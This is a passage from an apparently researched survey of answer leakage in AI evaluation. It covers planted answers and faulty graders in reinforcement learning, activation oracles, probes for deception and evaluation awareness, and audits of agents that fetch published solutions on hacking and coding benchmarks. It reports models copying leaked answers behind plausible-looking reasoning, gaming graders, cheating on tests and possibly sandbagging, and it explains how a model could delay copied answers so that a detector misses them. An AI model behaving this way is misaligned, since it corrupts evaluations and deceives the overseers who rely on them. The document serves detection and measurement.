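Each PaperGym task has ten specific criteria, so there is about one inferable criterion for every three tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote these criteria, and it may judge its own work differently from others' work. Some inferable criteria are appropriate. If a researcher asks for a method that doesn't use labelled images, for example, a grader should check that the plan provides one. A criterion becomes a problem when a model can satisfy it by repeating the request without explaining how to fulfil that request.

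The effect on training is harder to judge. PaperGym uses a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight responses to a question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight responses satisfy an easy criterion, that criterion gives none of them an advantage. It rewards paraphrasing only when some responses restate the question and others do not.

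Wang and colleagues also compared a model trained on PaperGym with one trained on RubricHub Science. Judges preferred the PaperGym model's plan in 58.1% of three-way comparisons and the RubricHub Science model's in 28.2%. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of inferable criteria. The experiment also gave the rubric to a teacher as privileged information instead of using it as the source of a reward.

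In a separate test, the student scored higher on a benchmark of methodological innovation when its teacher had the rubric (14.2) than when its teacher had the reference answer (13.1). One explanation is that a rubric allows many good plans besides the one in the reference answer. But the benchmark also uses rubrics, which may favour a student that learned from them.

### Answers planted in reinforcement learning

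Reinforcement learning can teach a model to rely on an answer leaked in its prompt, even if the answer isn't labeled as one. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) put the gold answer before each mathematics question, where it looked like a problem number. The reward depended only on the final answer. For coding problems, they put a solution in the prompt and told the model not to cheat, and to say if it used the solution.

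They also planted faults in the graders. One mathematics grader accepted any negative number as correct, and one coding grader accepted any program containing the word "else". These faults let a model game the grader, but they don't reveal the answer.

The models learned to exploit the planted answers. After training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model copied the number placed before the question, and it failed when the researchers removed that number or replaced it with a wrong one. Its written reasoning often looked like a real attempt to solve the problem. In some cases, the reasoning contained a calculation error that led to the planted number.

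When the researchers made the answer harder to read, for example by replacing 12 with 3 × 3 + 3, the model took longer to learn the shortcut but still reached nearly the maximum reward. In another experiment, only about a quarter of the questions came with an answer, and the model learned to use it on those. This setup is closer to ordinary training data, which developers assemble from many sources, only some of which may be faulty.

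Wang and colleagues planted every flaw, so their results do not show how often leaked answers occur in real training runs. Flawed rewards do occur without being planted. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* removed TAU-bench's tool for transferring customers to a human because models kept exploiting it for reward. In *PaperGym*, reinforcement learning led the model to write longer plans that matched more criteria, but judges then preferred its plans less often for scientific soundness. Both are cases of grader gaming, and the unplanted leak in *Self-Distilled RLVR* came through a teacher, so none of the three is evidence about answers in prompts.

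### Detecting a leak by cutting the reasoning short

A model that copies a leaked answer knows it before it has done any reasoning. Wang and colleagues use this to detect copying, with a method they call TRACE:

1. Cut off the model's written reasoning at several points.
2. Make the model give a final answer at each point.
3. Calculate the average reward for the answers at each point. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per point.
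4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning that the model had completed, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose the cuts come after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. A model that copies the answer might get average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.98. A model that solves the problem might get 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of about 0.28. TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

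Wang and colleagues used F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, to compare TRACE with a larger language model that read the full reasoning for signs of cheating. When every mathematics prompt in training contained the answer, TRACE scored close to 1.0 and the larger model about 0.7. For code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. Reading the reasoning worked better when the planted answer was a calculation, because the model being checked then had to write out the steps.

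TRACE can also help find a leak that nobody suspects. The researchers divided responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the planted problem numbers.

With TRACE, an early correct answer may just mean that the question was easy or that the model had memorized the answer. Replacing the suspected leak with a wrong answer is a better test, but the evaluator has to know where the leak is. TRACE is also less suitable for multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answer without much reasoning.

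The threshold is reliable only if the model did not exploit leaks before reinforcement learning, which may not be true of more capable models. Anthropic's experiment with hints showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 could use an answer in the prompt without special training. If a model already exploits leaks, a developer would need to set the threshold using questions known to be free of them. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalizing high TRACE scores during training would teach a model to delay the copied answer until the end of its reasoning, where the method could no longer detect it.

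## Evidence that leaks distort safety and interpretability claims

A leaked answer can make an AI system look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on what the test measures. In a test of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers, a leak overstates the danger. GPT-5, for example, earned credit for hacking skill when it downloaded a published walkthrough for a Cybench challenge. When the test measures a safeguard, such as a lie detector or a program that monitors agents for sabotage, a leak makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. If the test prompts reveal which replies are lies, a detector may catch every lie in the test but miss most lies in ordinary use.

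Overstating a hazard can lead a developer to restrict a model needlessly, and it can hide later gains in capability. Suppose a model scores 45% on a hacking test but would score 30% without a leak. If the evaluators then close the leak and the next model scores 50%, hacking ability seems to have risen by 5 points when it has really risen by 20. This example is hypothetical. Measuring the error in a real dangerous-capability result would require rerunning the test with the leak closed.

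A failure is more informative when the agent had access to the answer, because an agent that fails with the answer would very probably fail without it. This holds only if the agent noticed the answer and was trying to succeed. Some agents on AssistantBench came across a gold answer and didn't use it, and a model that deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) could also ignore a leaked answer.

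### Descriptions of a model's internal state

While a language model processes a text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Researchers study them to learn what a model represents but doesn't write, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. One approach uses a second language model, called the verbalizer, to describe the activations of the first, called the target, in ordinary language. This is useful for safety only if the description gives an auditor information beyond the text the target was processing, because the auditor can already read that text.

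Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined whether a common benchmark can show that verbalizers convey privileged information, meaning information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting it. In the benchmark, the target model reads a text that mentions, for instance, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. The six categories of question include which sport an athlete plays and which company makes a product.

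They tested two verbalizers. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an untrained copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy and gives it the activations for the whole text. The baseline was the same model given the text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over the six categories.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
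| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The baseline did at least as well as either verbalizer, even though the scoring favored Patchscopes. Patchscopes produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and was counted as correct if any of those outputs had the right answer.

These results show that a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that a verbalizer revealed anything beyond the input text, though they don't prove that the verbalizers ignored the target's internal state. The conditional-information formula should therefore condition on the input text.

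A verbalizer never receives the text directly, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained another model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then asked an ordinary Llama model the benchmark questions about the reconstructed text. Llama also scored about 64% this way, averaged over the six categories. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by text inversion, which means working out what the target was reading and answering from that.

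### Knowledge that only one model has

The verbalizer can also answer from its own memory, since any model that recognises "United States" can name the dollar. To rule this out, Li and colleagues trained a target on biographies of invented people and attributes, such as made-up foods and countries. They then gave the target a prompt about one of these people and tested whether the verbalizer could name the person's attributes. Both methods scored zero in all six categories.

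Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment by teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. A faithful description of the target's knowledge would contain none of them. LIT still gave the invented answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the category, and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version, so guessing could explain the lowest scores, but probably not LIT's 45% for favourite foods.

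These models were small, and zero accuracy could also mean that the activations did not contain the facts in a readable form. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to the criticism in *Activation Oracles* with a more broadly trained verbalizer, which they call an activation oracle. They trained it on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts and the prediction of nearby words.

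In their version of the invented-people test, the prompt contained only a name, and the oracle had never seen the biographies. It named the right attribute about 14% of the time for open-weight targets, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time. In another test, the targets were models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

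Neither the prompt nor the oracle's memory could have supplied these answers, so activation oracles can read some information from inside a model. But they miss most of it. When asked directly, the open-weight targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people.

### Identical words with different internal states

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on problems closer to safety work. In one test, the target had to solve a problem that either included all the necessary information or left some out. The test used neutral phrases that occurred in both kinds of solution, such as "That means we only need to", where the words were the same but the target's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

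They also asked the oracle why a reasoning model was about to abandon its current approach. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They then changed an earlier step of the reasoning so that the model would abandon its approach for a different reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword that appeared just before the activations it received.

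Removing the activations altogether is another useful control. Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracle, a modified copy of the target model, revealed the censored facts more readily without any activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened the censorship, so its answers were not evidence of what the target was hiding.

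The oracle did succeed in one test that text inversion can't easily explain. A weak "pirate" signal added to the target's activations left its writing almost unchanged. The oracle detected the signal, but a language model that read only the text did not.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scoring caused part of the disappointing performance. The oracles tend to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question, which gave 50% accuracy in a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. But the oracle's probability of "Yes" was usually higher when that was the right answer, and the AUC was 0.83. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.60 in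 their own test of the same behaviour.

Bauer and colleagues also found that the original oracle could beat a text-only baseline if it received enough activations. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the activation for one token and 2.10 with activations for 50 tokens. The 50-token score was higher than the target model's score when it answered the same question from the full text. But they acknowledge that an auditor can often learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

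### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic uses a newer kind of verbalizer to audit its models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

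Repeating the input text could earn some of that reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five of their tests of what the descriptions reveal. They therefore use the tests only to compare autoencoders with one another, and the leak doesn't undermine that comparison.

In one of their case studies, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, while the autoencoder's description of its activations did mention it. The description might simply have repeated the system prompt, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in it, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random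 change. This suggests that the description matched something that influenced the answer, even though the same information was in the prompt.

An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in a description is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions could always be matched to the right activation. But true descriptions won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions that contained one, two or four false claims.

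Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. Qwen received either the text or a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations at four to eight points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

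Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone, so the result of an input-only baseline depends on which model reads the input. The autoencoder reveals something that Qwen couldn't report, but an auditor with access to Opus 4.8 would do better to show it the text. The autoencoder had also received extra training, which may have made it better at guessing such attributes. A stricter baseline would give the text-only model comparable training.

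### Explanations that state the label

Natural-language explanations can also leak answers. Researchers sometimes judge an explanation by its simulatability, which is whether it helps an observer predict the model's output. That output is the gold answer in the test. If a model labels a film review "negative" and its explanation is "the review is negative", the observer will predict the label correctly without learning why the model produced it.

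Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction in which a language model acts as the observer and predicts each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the output from it alone. The method measures how much adding the explanation to the input improves the observer's accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averages the two results.

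Here is an invented test with ten explanations:

| Explanations | Number | Correct from input alone | Correct from input and explanation | Gain per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the correction, the explanations seem to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.4. The adjusted score is lower, (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25, because the explanations helped only when they revealed the label.

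The score can also be negative. Hase and colleagues cite a multiple-choice question about when people buy more products. The correct answer is "economic boom", but the human explanation only repeated a wrong option, "being able to use". The observer answered correctly without the explanation and incorrectly with it, so the item scored −1.

The test for leaking is crude because it counts lucky guesses as leaks. It can also count a good explanation as a leak. If the film explanation is that the reviewer walked out in disgust, the observer can predict "negative" from that alone, even though it is a real reason. Hase and colleagues do not regard leaking as a fault in itself, and they estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. In the second dataset, about 30 of every 1,000 explanations would not leak, yet those 30 would determine half the score.

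### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Asking the observer about a different input avoids much of this problem, because repeating the original output no longer answers the question. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders (which break activations into simpler features).

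The researchers looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then changed the prompts to find its cause. In one case, the model Gemma misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An observer, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed change, and estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. It could use one of the three tools up to five times.

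None of the tools improved on the conversation alone, for either target model or for observers from any of the three companies. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. A language model found an explicit statement of the cause in the autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

This result is compatible with the oracle's success at finding secret words. A secret word trained into a model stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, something in the prompt often causes the behaviour, so a tool that reports the prompt's contents adds little. However, the test excluded interventions on the model, since those could come close to running the experiment that the observer was supposed to predict.

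Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four case studies from Anthropic's autoencoder paper. They described each odd behaviour to Opus without naming the cause the autoencoder had helped to find, and Opus could guess all four causes. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have contained hints.

### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models are meant to be interpretable because they predict a label from human-readable concepts. For example, a model might estimate a bird's wing colour and other visible features, then predict its species from those estimates. A person should be able to understand the prediction by reading the estimates.

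*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues that shows how a concept bottleneck model can leak information through its concepts. The model must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, the true concepts determine the answer for a fifth of the images. The rest are evenly split between odd and even, so the true concepts allow an accuracy of at most 60%. But the first stage of the model passes probabilities to the second stage instead of a yes or no. It might give a 7 a 2% chance of being a 4, and a 0 a 0.1% chance. The second stage can learn which small differences go with odd digits, and any accuracy above 60% comes from this leaked information.

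The accuracy is real, because the model is allowed to use the image, but the leak undermines the claim that the named concepts explain the prediction.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates leakage by comparing a classifier given only the true concepts with one also given the model's estimates of them. In tests that used only artificial data, the measured leakage fell in nearly all settings as the researchers reduced the leak. However, the results varied with the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, although the true amount of leaked information cannot be. The measure therefore seems better for comparing models than for giving an exact amount of leakage.

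A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied a related measure to four designs, with one training run each. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002. ECBM scored low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts leak almost nothing but don't explain the prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts side routes around the concepts as a source of leakage.

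### Cues in tests of deception detectors

To test a lie detector for AI, researchers need replies that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. Researchers often create deceptive replies by instructing a model to lie. The detector is often a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations. These activations can carry traces of the instruction, which the probe could use to identify the deceptive replies.

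*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how the choice of training examples can mislead a probe. In its experiments, the prompt states a fact, such as the setting of an access flag, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. If researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true answer always matches the answer the model should give, so the probe may learn to track the prescribed answer instead of the truth.

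Such probes had an AUC near zero on conversations with rivals, which means they almost always classified the lie as the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000, so the activations already contained the information about the truth. In another comparison, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The easier test with allies therefore overstated the first probe's value as a safeguard, although the task was artificial and had only two possible answers.

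A similar problem affects probes for evaluation awareness, which try to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A typical training set contrasts benchmark questions with casual chats, so the probe may learn to recognise multiple-choice formatting. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from context by adding tests written as casual conversation and real user requests rewritten in benchmark format. According to the summary of the results in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), standard probes mainly tracked format, but a probe trained on paired examples, in which format did not reveal the context, could still detect a real signal.

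Cues may also affect other deception probes, but the size of the effect is unknown. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and the choice of training data only 2.5%. The paper concludes that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but the figures are also consistent with probes that respond to the wording of the instruction. Some evidence against such a simple explanation comes from earlier probes, cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, that were trained on contrasting instructions and reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on separate examples of strategic deception.

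*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) removes the cue by giving its probe the question and the reply but not the system prompt that told the model to lie. It also tests the probe on types of lie that were not in its training data. Another cue may remain, because a reply in the training data counts as a lie only if it is false. A probe could do well on that data by recognising false statements, and such a probe would also flag honest mistakes.

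*Telling FIBS* (2026) instead puts the same kind of cue in both the honest and the deceptive examples. In one pair, the correct answer is C and both prompts include a hint from an answer key. In the honest example, the hint is for C and the model answers C. In the deceptive one, the hint is for D and the model argues for D without mentioning the key. Each transcript ends with a follow-up question, and answering "Yes" is truthful in the honest example but a lie in the deceptive one. The probe's score is the difference between its readings for "Yes" and "No", which should cancel out much of the effect of the rest of the transcript.

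The probe scored this deceptive example higher than all 197 honest examples from the same model. The hint can't explain the higher score, because both examples have one. But the deceptive example also contains a wrong answer, while the honest one contains a right answer. Adding cases in which a model conceals its use of a correct hint would help show whether the probe responds to the deception or to the error.

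## Surveys of the field and a comparison of auditing methods

People usually find a leak because they have a reason to look for one, so a collection of known leaks cannot show how common leaks are. Surveys give better evidence, because researchers check many papers or evaluations using the same questions.

### Leakage in machine-learning-based science

The best-known survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), covers research that treats a trained model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim. It collects 22 reviews, from 17 fields including medicine and computer security, in which researchers searched for errors in their own field's publications. Every review reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers.

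Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The researchers did not separate training data from test data. They may have had no test set, processed the two sets together, used both to choose the model's inputs, or left duplicates in both.
- The model received an illegitimate input, such as a patient's blood-pressure medication in a study that predicts high blood pressure.
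- The test data did not match the claim. They may have come from an earlier period than the training data, from the same patients, or from an unrepresentative sample.

This category is much wider than answer leakage. An illegitimate input is a passive leak, and duplicates resemble training-data contamination, but an unrepresentative sample gives the model no information about any answer.

The figure of 294 is a lower bound. Different fields use different words for the same mistakes, so Kapoor and Narayanan could not search systematically, and most of the reviewers had read the papers without checking the code. In their own study of civil war prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan found that all the papers claiming a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older statistical method, depended on leakage. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone.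 After the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

The total also depends on who is counting and when. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reported 329 affected papers, including all 62 in a review of radiology. A later list, on Princeton University's web page of the same title, includes only 16 of those 62. By May 2024, that list had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields, with 156 from one review of legal research. Among reviews that give both the number of papers examined and the number affected, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers to all 17 papers on satellite imaging.

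### What evaluators disclose

Angulo and colleagues surveyed AI evaluations in August 2026, counting what evaluators disclose, not how often something went wrong. They distinguish five types of contamination by the precaution each one gets past. The table shows how many documents reported fully on each type and how many at least mentioned it.

| Type | How the model gains an advantage | Main precaution | Full report | Any mention |
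|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item was in the training data | Keep the test set private | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | The source behind the item was in the training data | Ask questions that combine several sources | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | The training data included the outcome that the model has to predict | Ask about events still undecided when training ended | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | The item is new, but the training data covered its pattern thoroughly | Change names and numbers, then compare scores | 8% | 11% |
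| Acquired | The system obtains the answer during the test | Isolate the run and review its transcript | 5% | 38% |

Two people from outside the research team coded the documents. The results cover 38 of them: 12 system cards (developers' reports on new models), 19 benchmark papers and 7 third-party reports. In each document, the coders judged only the evaluation behind the first capability score. The standard for acquired answers was lenient, since one concrete statement, such as that the agent had no network access, counted as a full report.

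The 5% for acquired answers is one document out of the 21 in which the system could reach information outside its own parameters. One coder had excluded that document altogether, and without it the figure is 0%. None of the 38 documents addresses all five types.

Evaluators may take precautions, such as isolating their runs, without reporting them, since a system card may describe dozens of evaluations in limited space. The survey therefore shows how little a reader can check, not how many scores are wrong.

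The coders also disagreed about when the acquired type applies. They gave the same code in 55% of the 29 documents used to measure agreement. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten of the 18 disagreements that remained after a clarification were over whether the type applied at all. One coder ruled it out for several agents that plainly had access to a code repository, while the other applied it to a test without tools. The share of full reports could be from 0% to 45%, depending on how one settles the disputed cases.

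Angulo and colleagues have since replaced the written definition with a rule under which an evaluator checks separately for a persistent environment, a path to the network, and any other channel outside the system's parameters. Nobody has yet tested whether coders agree more often under the new rule.

### Why reported rates range from 0.1% to 63%

Reviews of actual runs give rates of leakage, but these differ enormously, partly because the reviewers count different things. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It looks for a published solution in 40 of them and finds one in 25. It passes 50 tasks, 20 of them with a solution it found, and would have passed 12 of those 20 anyway. A reviewer could truthfully report any of these figures:

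- The agent tried to find a solution in 40% of runs.
- It saw a solution in 25% of runs.
- It passed with a leaked solution in 20% of runs.
- It used a leaked solution in 40% of its passes.
- Leakage raised its score by 8 percentage points.

The published rates below differ in what the reviewers counted, in the denominator, and in what the agents could reach.

| Reviewers | Benchmark and models | Access | What they counted | Rate |
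|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified, five models | Internet | Fixes taken from newer code | 0.1% of logs |
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench, models up to GPT-5 | Internet, through programming tools | Solutions found online | 0.3% of logs |
| Gupta and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Later Git history, no internet | Tasks in which the agent printed the commit with the gold fix, solved or not | 4.7% of tasks |
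| Kouremetis | Cybench, 22 models | Web search tools | Passes with any sign of cheating | 37.1% of passes |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | Internet and later Git history | Solutions that retrieved the known fix | 63% of passes |

Adding NVIDIA's experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual would widen the range further. One model in that experiment succeeded after an exploit in 72.1% of all its runs, but this figure includes fixes the model wrote from memory.

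The two Cybench rates are the easiest to compare because the tasks come from the same benchmark. Kouremetis's 37.1% becomes about 15% as a share of all runs. Meerkat, an earlier audit that Kouremetis cites, found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs, so the choice of denominator cannot explain the whole difference.

The choice of models explains some of it. In Kouremetis's tests, which gave every model the same tasks, tools and neutral prompt, eight of GPT-5.4's ten passes involved cheating, compared with four of GPT-5.5's 19. Only DeepSeek's R1-0528 never cheated. CAISI had also tested that model and found no Cybench challenge that it solved with an online solution. An average over mostly older models can therefore be low even if some newer models cheat often.

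The tools and the prompt also matter. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Kouremetis supplied tools made for searching and reading it. When Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, the share of passes that involved cheating fell from 37.1% to 14.7%, and to 5.9% under the strictest prompt. Kouremetis suggests that some other evaluators' standard instructions may already suppress cheating.

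*CTFusion* (2026) describes a similar comparison on NYU CTF Bench, another set of hacking challenges. One agent solved 12.59% of them, and a version with web access solved 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts at cheating, including 63 in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source. One software package gave access to every flag in the benchmark. Ordinary research may account for part of the improvement.

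Reviewers also define cheating differently. CAISI's rates include only cheating that led directly to a solution, whereas Kouremetis's can include passes in which searching for a published solution didn't help. The UK AI Security Institute's rates, which The Decoder reports, include failed attempts.

Attempts to find leaked answers can be common even when nothing leaks. Gui tested models on bugs in three large software projects, including the Linux kernel, after blocking the network and removing all later history. Nearly every model still searched for the fix. Gui chose hard problems, and attempts were most frequent on the hardest, so a benchmark of easier tasks would probably give a lower rate. Gui also counted listing a repository's full history as honest, though it is a borderline case, because programmers do it routinely.

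### Frequent use and a small effect on the score

A model can use leaked answers often without inflating its score much, as Jain's rerun showed. Kouremetis's prompt experiment is another example. With the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 tasks, but cheated on 11 of them. Kouremetis calls this an inflation of 2.4 times, because only eight passes were clean. But when the prompt asked for a legitimate solution, the same model passed 20 tasks with no sign of cheating, so it could apparently have solved most of the tasks without cheating under the neutral prompt too. Under the strictest prompt it passed 14, also cleanly, so either the results vary a good deal between runs or the threat of failure made the model too cautious.

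Across all 22 models, 41.5% of attempts passed with the neutral prompt, and 34.4% passed without cheating with the strictest one. If the strictest prompt only stopped the cheating, cheating inflated the pass rate by about 7 points. Counting every pass that involved cheating as a failure gives an estimate of 15 points.

How often an agent views a leaked answer is no better a guide to how much the leak inflates its score. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 printed the commit with the gold fix in 5.3% of tasks, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6. But removing the later history lowered GPT-5.4's score by 3.3 points and Opus 4.6's by 6.9.

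### Which audit finds which leak

No audit covers every channel, and the cheap ones rarely measure the effect on the score.

| Audit | What it can detect | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| String and path scan | Answers, file names or benchmark names in prompts, files and links | Little computing, plus time to read false alarms | Paraphrases and hints missing from the search list |
| Question-only or no-retrieval baseline | Questions the model can answer without the component under test | One extra run, usually cheap | What a retriever fetched |
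| Closed-channel rerun | The effect of one channel on the score | A second full evaluation | Other channels, and any loss of legitimate help |
| Do-nothing agent | Passes that require no work | Very little, since it needs no model | Leaks that an agent has to look for |
| Planted leak | Whether a system uses a certain kind of leak, or an audit catches it | Building altered tasks | How often such leaks occur naturally |
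| Canary string | Copies of the benchmark in training data or search results | Almost nothing | Copies without the string |
| Transcript review | Searches, downloads and file access by the agent | Model time and human checking | Passive leaks and unrecorded actions |
| Graded-fraction report | Runs that never reached the grader | One division | Mistakes in the grades themselves |
| Provenance tags | Grader actions stored as the agent's actions | One extra field per action | Answers the agent saw during the run |
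| Per-run disclosure | Channels that the evaluator left open or unchecked | A short form | False or mistaken entries |

Scans and canary strings work well before a test, when an evaluator can still fix any problems they reveal. A scan needs a comparison group to interpret the number of matches, as the matched bug reports from outside SWE-bench showed. A canary string also helps after a test, because an evaluator who puts one in the answer key can search the logs for it.

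### Separating retrieval from memory

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and passes them to a language model. It compares the model's accuracy when given exactly the right documents with its accuracy in a no-retrieval baseline, a run in which the model answers without any documents. The difference is the most that a perfect retriever could contribute.

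On QASC, a set of science questions, GPT-5 scored 75% with no documents and 93% with the right ones, so a perfect retriever could add only 18 points. Even with a useless retriever, the system would score about 75%, as long as the documents did not mislead the model. A high score on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that the retriever works well.

Liu and colleagues' method, SeedRG, rewrites such questions so that memory is less useful:

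1. A language model identifies the people, places and other entities in a question and its documents, and maps how the facts connect.
2. It replaces each entity with another of the same type. For a question about where a film's composer was born, for example, it could change the film, the composer and the town.
3. It makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the documents.
4. A check confirms that the new question requires the same chain of reasoning.
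5. A model tries the new question three times without documents. If any response contains the answer, SeedRG rejects the question and tries other replacements.

The table gives GPT-5's results on three benchmarks. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA both require a model to combine several facts.

| Benchmark | Version | No documents | Right documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Original | 50.0% | 83.8% | 33.8 points |
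| HotpotQA | SeedRG | 1.4% | 43.2% | 41.8 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Original | 62.9% | 82.9% | 20.0 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | SeedRG | 11.4% | 57.1% | 45.7 points |
| QASC | Original | 75.0% | 93.0% | 18.0 points |
| QASC | SeedRG | 14.0% | 85.0% | 71.0 points |

SeedRG greatly reduced how much GPT-5 could answer from memory. Liu and colleagues also report that four retrieval methods performed about equally well on the original benchmarks but differed clearly on the new ones.

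They say that SeedRG preserves the difficulty of the reasoning, but this is doubtful for HotpotQA, where GPT-5's accuracy with the right documents fell from 83.8% to 43.2%. Memory may have helped the model on the original questions even when it had the documents. The rewritten questions may also be harder, or some may be faulty. The room for improvement did not always grow, either. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, it shrank from 50.0 to 47.3 points.

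When a model scores low without documents and much higher with them, the retriever may have found legitimate evidence, or it may have fetched the benchmark's answer key. The evaluator has to inspect what the retriever returned to tell which.

### Reruns that change more than one thing

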